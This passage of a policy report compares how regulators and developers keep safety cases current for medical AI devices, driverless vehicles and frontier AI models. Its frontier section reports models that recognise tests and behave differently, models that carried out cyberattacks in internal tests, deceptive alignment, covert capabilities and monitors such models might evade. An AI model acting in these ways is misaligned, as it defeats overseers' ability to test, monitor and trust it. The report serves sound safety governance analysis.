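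Outsiders often lack the information to check how well a device works for particular groups of patients. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that only 26 of the 168 public summaries from 2024 reported patients' race or ethnicity. The FDA now recommends that labels describe each update, the data behind it and the device's current performance. These labels would help if manufacturers included results for each group.

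*From Bench to Bedside* describes further draft guidance on AI devices, which the agency proposed in 2025. The draft discusses monitoring plans to detect data drift and respond to safety problems. It addresses the right problem, but it was not yet settled policy.

Generative AI adds another difficulty, because manufacturers may use one language model to judge another's answers and choose updates based on the scores. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the FDA's guidance on plans sets no validation thresholds for such judges. In a 2026 discussion paper, the FDA suggests retesting modified devices against benchmarks and asks how to evaluate an AI supervisor, but does not specify what evidence is needed for an update chosen by an AI judge. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* proposes that manufacturers carry out an independent clinical evaluation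 of every such update under the plan's modification protocol.

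## Road vehicles: keeping an approved safety case current

The FDA can approve changes to a medical device in advance. European road authorities instead approve a vehicle together with the manufacturer's process for keeping it safe, and then require reports on how the vehicle performs. The manufacturer is the first to judge whether new software needs another approval. In the United States, no federal authority has to approve a safety case before driverless cars carry passengers.

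### The United Nations rules

On 24 June 2026 the UN Economic Commission for Europe adopted the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two versions because countries regulate vehicles differently. UN Regulation 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. Other countries, including the United States, can turn Global Technical Regulation 26 into national law.

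Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect in late January 2027.

The manufacturer must run audited safety processes, test the system credibly and provide structured evidence that it poses no unreasonable risk, according to Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026). Once the vehicle is on the road, the manufacturer must monitor and report on its performance. Japan's representative explained that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and reports from service than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

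Regulators are still working out how to apply this. In September 2026 Britain pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching provision for assessing them. Guidance on how to structure a safety case and which events to report is due for adoption in March 2027. A new working group has until January 2029 to propose amendments. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the topics for this second phase include cars that a single AI model drives from camera image to steering command, and thresholds for system updates. Those thresholds may matter more than anything in the first edition for a system that engineers retrain every few months.

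### Approval and reporting in the European Union

Under the European Union's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), a national authority, or a technical service acting for it, assesses the manufacturer's safety argument. It spot-checks that the argument is understandable and logical and that the manufacturer has built what the documents describe. It also carries out or witnesses track and road tests.

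The manufacturer has to show that the vehicle does not increase risk compared with human driving, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. Retraining can make a network worse in one scenario without lowering its overall results, so the per-scenario requirement is valuable if the manufacturer repeats the tests on the new version.

The authority also audits the manufacturer's safety management system, meaning its processes for designing, testing, monitoring and updating the vehicle. The resulting certificate lasts at most three years, and the authority can check at any time that the manufacturer still qualifies for it. If the certificate lapses, the vehicle may also lose its approval.

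After approval, the manufacturer reports events on three timescales.

| Event | Deadline |
|---|---|
| A collision that causes an injury needing medical help, sets off an airbag or does serious damage | Without delay |
| Driving outside the approved conditions, failing to reach a safe stop when necessary, or changing the system to deal with a newly found unreasonable risk | One month |
| A summary of these events, plus others such as user errors, lost connections and maintenance problems | Every year |

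The annual report must show that performance on the road is consistent with what the authority assessed before launch. This is the right comparison for detecting practical drift because the baseline stays fixed.

However, deaths are too rare to reveal an inconsistency. The regulation's suggested limit is one death per 10 million hours of operation. Most driverless vehicles can enter the EU market only in small series of up to 1,500 registrations per type a year. If 1,500 vehicles each drove 10 hours a day, they would operate for about 5.5 million hours a year. A fleet three times as dangerous as the limit would have a 19 per cent chance of a year without a death. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the fleet met the limit would take about 30 million hours without a death, or about five and a half years at that rate.

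In March 2026 the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifted the cap only for automated parking, in which vehicles drive at no more than 30 kilometres per hour. The vehicles' operating manual must include a process for assessing planned changes to the place where they operate, so checking such changes becomes routine.

For faster vehicles, authorities need indicators that show changes in risk sooner than death counts do. In October 2026 the Commission presented tests of two candidates on a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The better one, the distance to the vehicle ahead, scored 0.883 for telling crashes from normal driving, which means it would rate a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88 per cent of the time. The score doesn't show how many false alarms a fleet would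 produce, because normal driving is far more common than crashing. The dataset records human drivers, so the indicator might overstate the danger of a computer that follows other cars closely but reacts faster.

### Which software changes need a new approval

The EU rules address the problem behind assumption A2 in the taxiing argument with a software identification number, which links the software in the vehicle to its approval. The number has to change only when new software alters what a unit does "as far as this Regulation is concerned". A network retrained on more night images still has the same function, although it may perform it differently.

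UN Regulation 156, which the EU rules refer to, sets out the details. The manufacturer needs an audited process for software updates, and before each release it must assess whether the update affects anything the authority approved. If it does, the manufacturer must apply for an extension of the approval or for a new one. Otherwise, it can release the update without asking the authority.

The EU rules are stricter about changes to sensors than about retraining. A manufacturer that changes a camera, or the options for installing it, must notify the authority, which then makes a further assessment. If the manufacturer retrains the network that reads the camera's images, it initially decides for itself whether the change matters, even though retraining could easily have the larger effect on safety.

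A shared identification number also makes in-service data harder to use. The vehicle stores the number with each event it records, but two retrained versions may share a number. The annual figures are totals for each type of vehicle, which can hide a bad release. Suppose the old version has 9 incidents in 9 million kilometres, and the new one has 5 in its first million. The combined rate is 1.4 per million kilometres, only 40 per cent above the old version's rate, although the new version's rate is five times as high as the old one's. Manufacturers could avoid this by reporting each version separately.

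The EU's road rules address online learning in a single sentence, which requires a manufacturer that uses "continuous learning algorithms" to document how they process data. Unlike EASA's rules for aircraft, the road rules therefore do not exclude learning in service, but they offer no method for approving it. The procedure for updates assumes that someone assesses each change before release, whereas a perception network that changed while the vehicle was driving could affect approved behaviour at any moment.

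### Britain and the United States

In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows the transport secretary to authorise vehicles that can drive themselves safely and legally. They must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and a company must take responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives. The government must monitor authorised vehicles and publish annual reports, and it can suspend or withdraw an authorisation. A company that withholds safety information or provides false information about safety may be committing a crime.

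The Law Commissions, whose review led to the Act, recommended that companies submit a safety case. Under the Act, secondary rules and the conditions of each authorisation set much of the detail, including what evidence companies provide, what data they report and which software changes need fresh approval. The government planned to have the full system working in the second half of 2027. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, expects the UN rules to help make deployment in Britain easier.

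US manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and can release new driving software without federal approval. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) acts mainly after release. Under the 2025 version of its reporting order, companies had to report the most serious crashes within five days. A company that finds a safety defect must file a recall, even if a software update has already fixed it.

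States can go further. In October 2023 California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, three weeks after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. The state also accused the company of misrepresenting safety information.

The United States supported the UN rules, but voting for a global technical regulation only obliges a country to consider adopting it. In July 2026 NHTSA began collecting comments for new voluntary guidance on automated driving, which may include chapters on safety cases and on monitoring after deployment. The comment period runs until July 2027. For now, US operators write safety cases mainly for their own use.

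### How Waymo changes its software

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has published its method for deciding when software is ready. Its 2023 paper *Building a Credible Case for Safety* treats safety partly as a prediction that engineers make before release and then compare with results on the road. Its 2025 paper on approving releases describes a review of the remaining risk for each new version.

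Two crashes in Phoenix on 11 December 2023 show part of this process. A Waymo car hit a pickup truck that was being towed backwards at an angle across two lanes. Waymo's software had predicted the pickup's path wrongly. A few minutes later, another Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo began installing corrected software nine days later and finished on 12 January 2024. In February it filed a recall covering 444 vehicles.

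| Step | What Waymo made public | What outsiders have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Data from the fleet | The two crashes | Whether other cars had near misses with towed vehicles |
| Diagnosis | The error in predicting the pickup's path | The analysis behind that explanation |
| New software | The release dates and the number of vehicles | The test results and the limits for passing |
| Safety case | The general method | Which claims changed, and how |

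The last row matters most for a dynamic assurance case, and it is the least visible. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024), written by employees of Edge Case Research, a company that advises developers of autonomous vehicles, proposes "live" safety cases for this purpose. When a safety performance indicator is breached, the operator should investigate, possibly with the fleet off the road, and then update the system or the argument.

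After the crashes with the towed pickup, Waymo would need new evidence that its software predicts the paths of towed vehicles. The crashes also cast doubt on the claim that engineers had identified the situations the cars would meet. Better predictions for towed vehicles would not restore confidence in that claim, so engineers would also have to ask why their tests had missed the situation and what else they might have missed for the same reason.

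Wagner and Carlan also warn developers against accepting low standards at launch on the grounds that later updates will fix the bugs. Making corrections quickly, as Waymo did, is an advantage only if they work.

### The school bus recall

A Waymo software update meant to stop its cars from illegally passing school buses did not work at first. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus whose lights were flashing. In Austin, the school district counted 19 illegal passes by 20 November, five of them after Waymo had told the district that it had updated the software. The district asked Waymo not to drive when children were getting on and off buses, and Waymo refused.

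In December NHTSA demanded more information, and Waymo filed a recall of just over 3,000 vehicles. The remedy was software Waymo had already installed by 17 November. The district reported more illegal passes after that date, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate vehicles, opened its own inquiry.

Nobody had to approve either correction, and NHTSA did not take the cars off the road while it investigated. The recall process established that the software had a defect, but it did not require Waymo to publish a revised argument or show in advance that the new version would stop for buses.

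Showing that the update had reduced violations would have taken many encounters with stopped school buses. Suppose the old software illegally passed one in every 200. If the update changed nothing, the cars would still have a 37 per cent chance of completing the next 200 encounters without a violation. Waymo would need about 600 consecutive encounters without one to be 95 per cent confident that the rate had fallen. Miles on roads without school buses would not count. Simulation and staged tests could supply the encounters more quickly, but only if they included whatever had caused the violations.

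European reporting rules would not necessarily have revealed the problem sooner. None of the passes described here involved a collision, so the duty to report without delay would not have applied. The one-month deadline would apply if Waymo changed the software to address what it considered a newly found, unreasonable risk. Otherwise, the passes might first have appeared in the annual report. The school district was a faster monitor than either reporting system because it could watch recordings from its own buses.

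A software fault can also affect every car at once. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed that manufacturers prepare an emergency recovery plan for failures across a fleet, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Such a plan could specify when the cars must stop operating near schools, so the decision would not depend on negotiation after the violations had begun.

### Updates that nobody approves individually

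None of these authorities has accepted a safety case that software revises by itself. The EU and Regulation 185 both allow people to revise one under an audited process. US operators can revise their arguments however they like, but only because no federal authority has to approve those arguments.

A Dutch proposal from October 2026 would give manufacturers more freedom. Authorities would audit how a manufacturer manages its AI, including its data, training, testing, change control and monitoring in operation, and would then not need to approve each model update or devise AI tests for each product. An FDA change control plan is narrower because it lists particular changes and the tests each must pass. The Dutch approach would suit frequent retraining, but a sound process can still produce a bad release. Waymo had a detailed release process when it issued the update that failed to stop the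 illegal passes. Authorities could reduce this risk by also requiring minimum results in important scenarios, such as stopping for school buses.

Live safety cases raise a different problem for approval, because the current argument may depend on evidence that no assessor has read. Wagner and Carlan want software to check claims against the latest evidence and identify which parts of the argument a change affects. Links in the argument would always lead to the newest version of each test report, but EU assessors have to record which versions of the documents they inspected. A manufacturer could keep a frozen copy of the approved case beside the live one and send the authority the differences, which would also show how much the live case had changed since approval.

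## Frontier AI models: safety cases for systems that are often replaced

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, may replace the whole model several times a year, whereas a manufacturer that retrains a car's perception network still has the same car doing the same job. Frontier developers also discover much of what a new model can do only after training it. If the new model can do something its predecessor could not, such as carry out a cyberattack, risk can rise even though the users and the surroundings stay the same.

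In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Buhl and colleagues argued that developers could already write rudimentary safety cases for frontier models, though cases for future systems would probably need research breakthroughs. They left for later research the question of when and how developers should update a case after deployment.

One type of argument in this literature, the inability argument, is that the model cannot cause serious harm, however people use or modify it. The evidence is a set of tests that the model fails. This argument weakens as models improve, because a more capable general-purpose model may start to pass the tests, whereas a better taxiing network makes G3 easier to support.

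### The 2024 proposal

Carmen Cârlan helped develop the "live" safety cases for autonomous vehicles described in the previous section. In *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), she and her colleagues applied similar methods, and the 2015 idea of a dynamic safety case, to general-purpose models. They proposed a management system that would help developers write a safety case and partly automate its revision.

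The proposal combines safety performance indicators with checkable safety arguments. Each indicator is tied to a claim, and each argument is linked to the documents and data behind it so that software can detect when the argument no longer matches them. A breached threshold or a failed check prompts a review of the affected claim, and people decide how to revise it.

Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated the system on a template for arguing that a model lacks unacceptable offensive cyber capabilities. The steps below use invented figures to show how an update to such a case could work.

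1. The developer claims that the model cannot give a novice significant help in attacking a company's network.
2. Before release, the model solves 2 of 50 test tasks that represent steps in such an attack.
3. The indicator is the share of tasks solved with the best available tools, and its threshold is 10 per cent.
4. Three months later, outside researchers publish software that helps the model to work through longer tasks. The developer repeats the tests, and the model now solves 9 of 50, or 18 per cent.
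5. Software marks the claim, and the claims that depend on it, for review. The developer's staff decide whether to restrict the model in the meantime.

The model's parameters did not change in this example, so a check on its version would have missed the problem.

New test results cannot repair the argument either, because its claim is now false. The developer needs to argue instead that the model could help an attacker but safeguards prevent it. That requires evidence about the safeguards, and about whether someone could steal the model and run it without them. People have to write this new argument, even if software can detect that the old one has failed.

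The indicator is also less precise than it looks. A model that solved 4 of the 50 tasks would be under the threshold, but its true success rate on such tasks could be as high as 17 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, a problem that doesn't arise with camera images of a runway. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, lists such behaviour among the limitations in its *Risk Report* (2026).

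### Templates for updates

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* includes a template for systems that keep changing. The template's top claim is that the system remains acceptably safe after a particular update. Four things support this claim: a controlled update process, a comparison with the previous version, indicators that stay within limits set in advance, and a record of who approved the revised case.

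The comparison is the weakest of the four because the template requires only that there be no statistically significant degradation. Suppose the old model complies with 2 per cent of harmful requests and the new one with 4 per cent. A test with 200 requests per model would miss this doubling roughly two times in three, so a developer could pass by testing too little. The test for Fibresolve, the lung-scan software, was better designed because it required evidence that the new version was not worse by more than a set margin.

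The researchers did not try the update template on a real system. Their case study used another template, for systems with no correct answers to test against. In a government pilot, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, replaced one of two human reviewers of tenders. On 200 synthetic tenders, inconsistency between reviewers was 2.8 per cent with the AI and 3.0 per cent without it. The researchers say their 5 per cent limit applies to the difference between these figures, but then compare it with the 2.8 per cent. Even on that stricter reading, inconsistency could rise by two-thirds, from 3.0 to 5 per cent, and the system would still pass.

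The pilot also depends on a model that another company controls. The researchers point out that suppliers may change such models without notice. A government department would then have to discover the change before it could repeat the comparison.

The researchers think continuous updating does not yet scale, because models change faster than people can document them rigorously. Live systems generate too much evidence, and software cannot easily restructure an argument when a system's behaviour changes. If a safety case had 200 indicators, each with a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm per day, staff would have to investigate an average of two false alarms a day in addition to any real ones. The researchers call for better automation, standards for tools, and agreement on which sources of live data to trust. At most a tenth of the 112 studies they reviewed linked claims both to monitoring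 in operation and to decisions about the system.

### The criticism from safety engineers

Some safety engineers have a more basic objection to frontier safety cases. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that the cases mostly justify a finished model. Habli also co-wrote the 2015 proposal. In their view, a developer who tests a model, finds nothing wrong and declares it safe has skipped most of the safety work. Aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and tests are only part of the evidence.

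They also find faults in how these cases use established methods. In one published argument, the claim that the model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no explanation of why that evidence is enough. They think a proposal to give pretraining, the first stage of training, its own safety case would separate decisions that affect one another.

Feakins and colleagues propose starting with hazards and following each one through the system's life. Developers would first try to eliminate a hazard, then reduce its likelihood or severity, and finally record the remaining risk and who accepted it. A hazard log would track this work. For help with making chemical or biological weapons, the entries might run as follows:

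- The training data include dangerous information that the developer cannot completely remove.
- Training on human feedback teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, but imperfectly.
- Further training, in which the model reasons about safety rules before answering, reduces the remaining risk.
- A named person accepts what is left, including side effects of the training, such as a greater tendency to flatter users.

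Their example argument, written in goal structuring notation, covers this hazard and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's aims. For each hazard, the argument separates the controls used during development, at deployment and after deployment.

A hazard log would help with frequent replacement because the hazards outlast the model. When developers train a successor, they can use the log to see which controls carry over and which need new evidence. The engine comparison is less convincing. Engineers can predict an engine's likely failures from its design, but AI developers cannot yet do this for a large neural network, so they must rely more on testing the finished model. Feakins and colleagues accept that many quantitative methods from safety engineering may not transfer to AI. Their example also uses evidence from published research and does not assess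 a particular model.

Their rule for when to stop reducing risk also has a gap. Under British practice, an operator reduces risk until further measures would cost grossly more than the improvement is worth. Feakins and colleagues note that the severity of an existential catastrophe seems infinite. If so, no finite cost would be disproportionate, and the developer could never stop reducing risk.

### How Anthropic revises its reports

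Anthropic's risk reports are the closest published equivalent to a safety case that a frontier developer keeps up to date. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), concluded that the risk of misaligned actions leading to catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims its developer did not intend. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks, wrote in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that Anthropic had argued the assessment would also apply to future models within a stated scope.

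Anthropic now publishes a report every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The August 2026 edition covers models that existed on 15 July, including Model 2, which only Anthropic's staff could use. It does not cover Opus 5, which Anthropic released later. Each edition therefore covers only the models that exist on a fixed date, and new ones can appear before outside reviewers have finished with it.

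Between February and August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic attributed the increase to recent security incidents involving its models, three of which had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests.

For eleven months, Anthropic did not notice that some of its systems lacked filters against weapons-related requests, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the gap was on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on models. The February report had not considered these platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic has since corrected its rating of that earlier risk from very low to low. An indicator of the share of traffic passing through the filters could have stayed at 100 per cent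 throughout if engineers had calculated it only for the platforms they had thought of.

Outside review raised further questions about the evidence. For the February report, Anthropic had surveyed its staff on whether its models could automate research. METR (2026) found that the sample was too small and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone, but agreed with it because of later tests and because no one had reported that the model had automated a key field. METR published a second review of the changes it expected Anthropic to make.

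The standard for judging a model can change along with the evidence. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) recommends that companies use safety cases to update their safety policies, and the policies to decide when new cases are due. Updating a policy makes sense when a safety case exposes a badly defined threshold. But the August report lists a new threshold for automated AI research among the changes since February, so the February and August ratings for that risk may not be comparable. Showing the August result under both thresholds would solve this.

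### METR's review of the misalignment argument

The August report sets out its misalignment argument as numbered claims, so we can consider how each would be affected if Anthropic replaced the model. The right-hand column below is an inference from the type of evidence for each claim.

| Claim about the models | Likely effect of replacing the model |
|---|---|
| They are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Needs new tests, and may become false as models improve |
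| Experience with earlier models makes hidden, severe misalignment unlikely | Carries over only if the new model is similar enough |
| Their particular training is somewhat unlikely to have caused it | Needs a new analysis if the training changes |
| Anthropic's alignment tests make it unlikely | Needs new tests |
| Monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe | May carry over, unless the new model is better at evading them |

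Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than the safeguards or the training meant to align them. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

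This reason for agreeing is the least likely to last, because developers are trying to make their models more capable. The agreement applies to the models of July 2026 and gives little reason to accept the same conclusion about their successors.

Jurkovic and colleagues also lacked confidence that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. Suppose a reader is 80 per cent sure that the risk is low. If the methods produce a "low" rating 90 per cent of the time when the risk is low, but also 60 per cent of the time when it is higher, the rating should raise that confidence only to 86 per cent. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, the reviewers thought that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

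METR's review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions before publication. METR is not a regulator, and Anthropic's staff were using the models long before the review appeared, so METR's agreement is an outside opinion on the risk rather than an approval of the safety case.

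A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was also mixed. The reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought that the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. SiliconANGLE describes this threshold as progress at twice its pace before AI began to accelerate it. Anthropic believed that its models had not crossed the threshold, but was less confident than before. According to ai.rud.is, the best task-based tests no longer helped much because the models had reached the top of the scale.

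A threshold is useful as a trigger only if people can tell when a model has crossed it. METR had access to private data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but much of the data had several plausible interpretations. According to METR, Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Readers can see METR's conclusion but cannot check most of the reasoning behind it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to speak of auditing such claims, because companies do not yet make standardised claims that an outsider could cleanly verify or refute.

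### The European code of practice

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets more definite rules for updates. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. Before placing a model with systemic risk on the EU market, a signatory must write a model report that explains why the risks are acceptable. The report must also list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, much like the conditions attached to conditional evidence.

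The signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification.

| Situation | Duty under the code |
|---|---|
| The developer deliberately makes such a change, for example through further training or access to new tools | Complete the risk assessment and update the report before releasing the change |
| A serious incident, a new use or a flaw in the tests undermines the justification | Update the report within a reasonable time |
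| The model is among the developer's most capable on the market | Update the report at least every six months, with exceptions, such as when a more capable model will replace it within a month |

Each update must include a record of what changed and why. The rule for deliberate changes addresses retraining more directly than Anthropic's periodic reports do, because it requires the new argument to be ready before the new version. But the developer is the first to judge whether a change is material, as with software updates for road vehicles.

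The code also requires a model report only for models placed on the market. Model 2 would not have needed one in July 2026, because only Anthropic's staff could use it. Yet Anthropic, in its own risk report, treats catastrophic harm from outside customers' use of its models as unlikely compared with harm from use inside the company.
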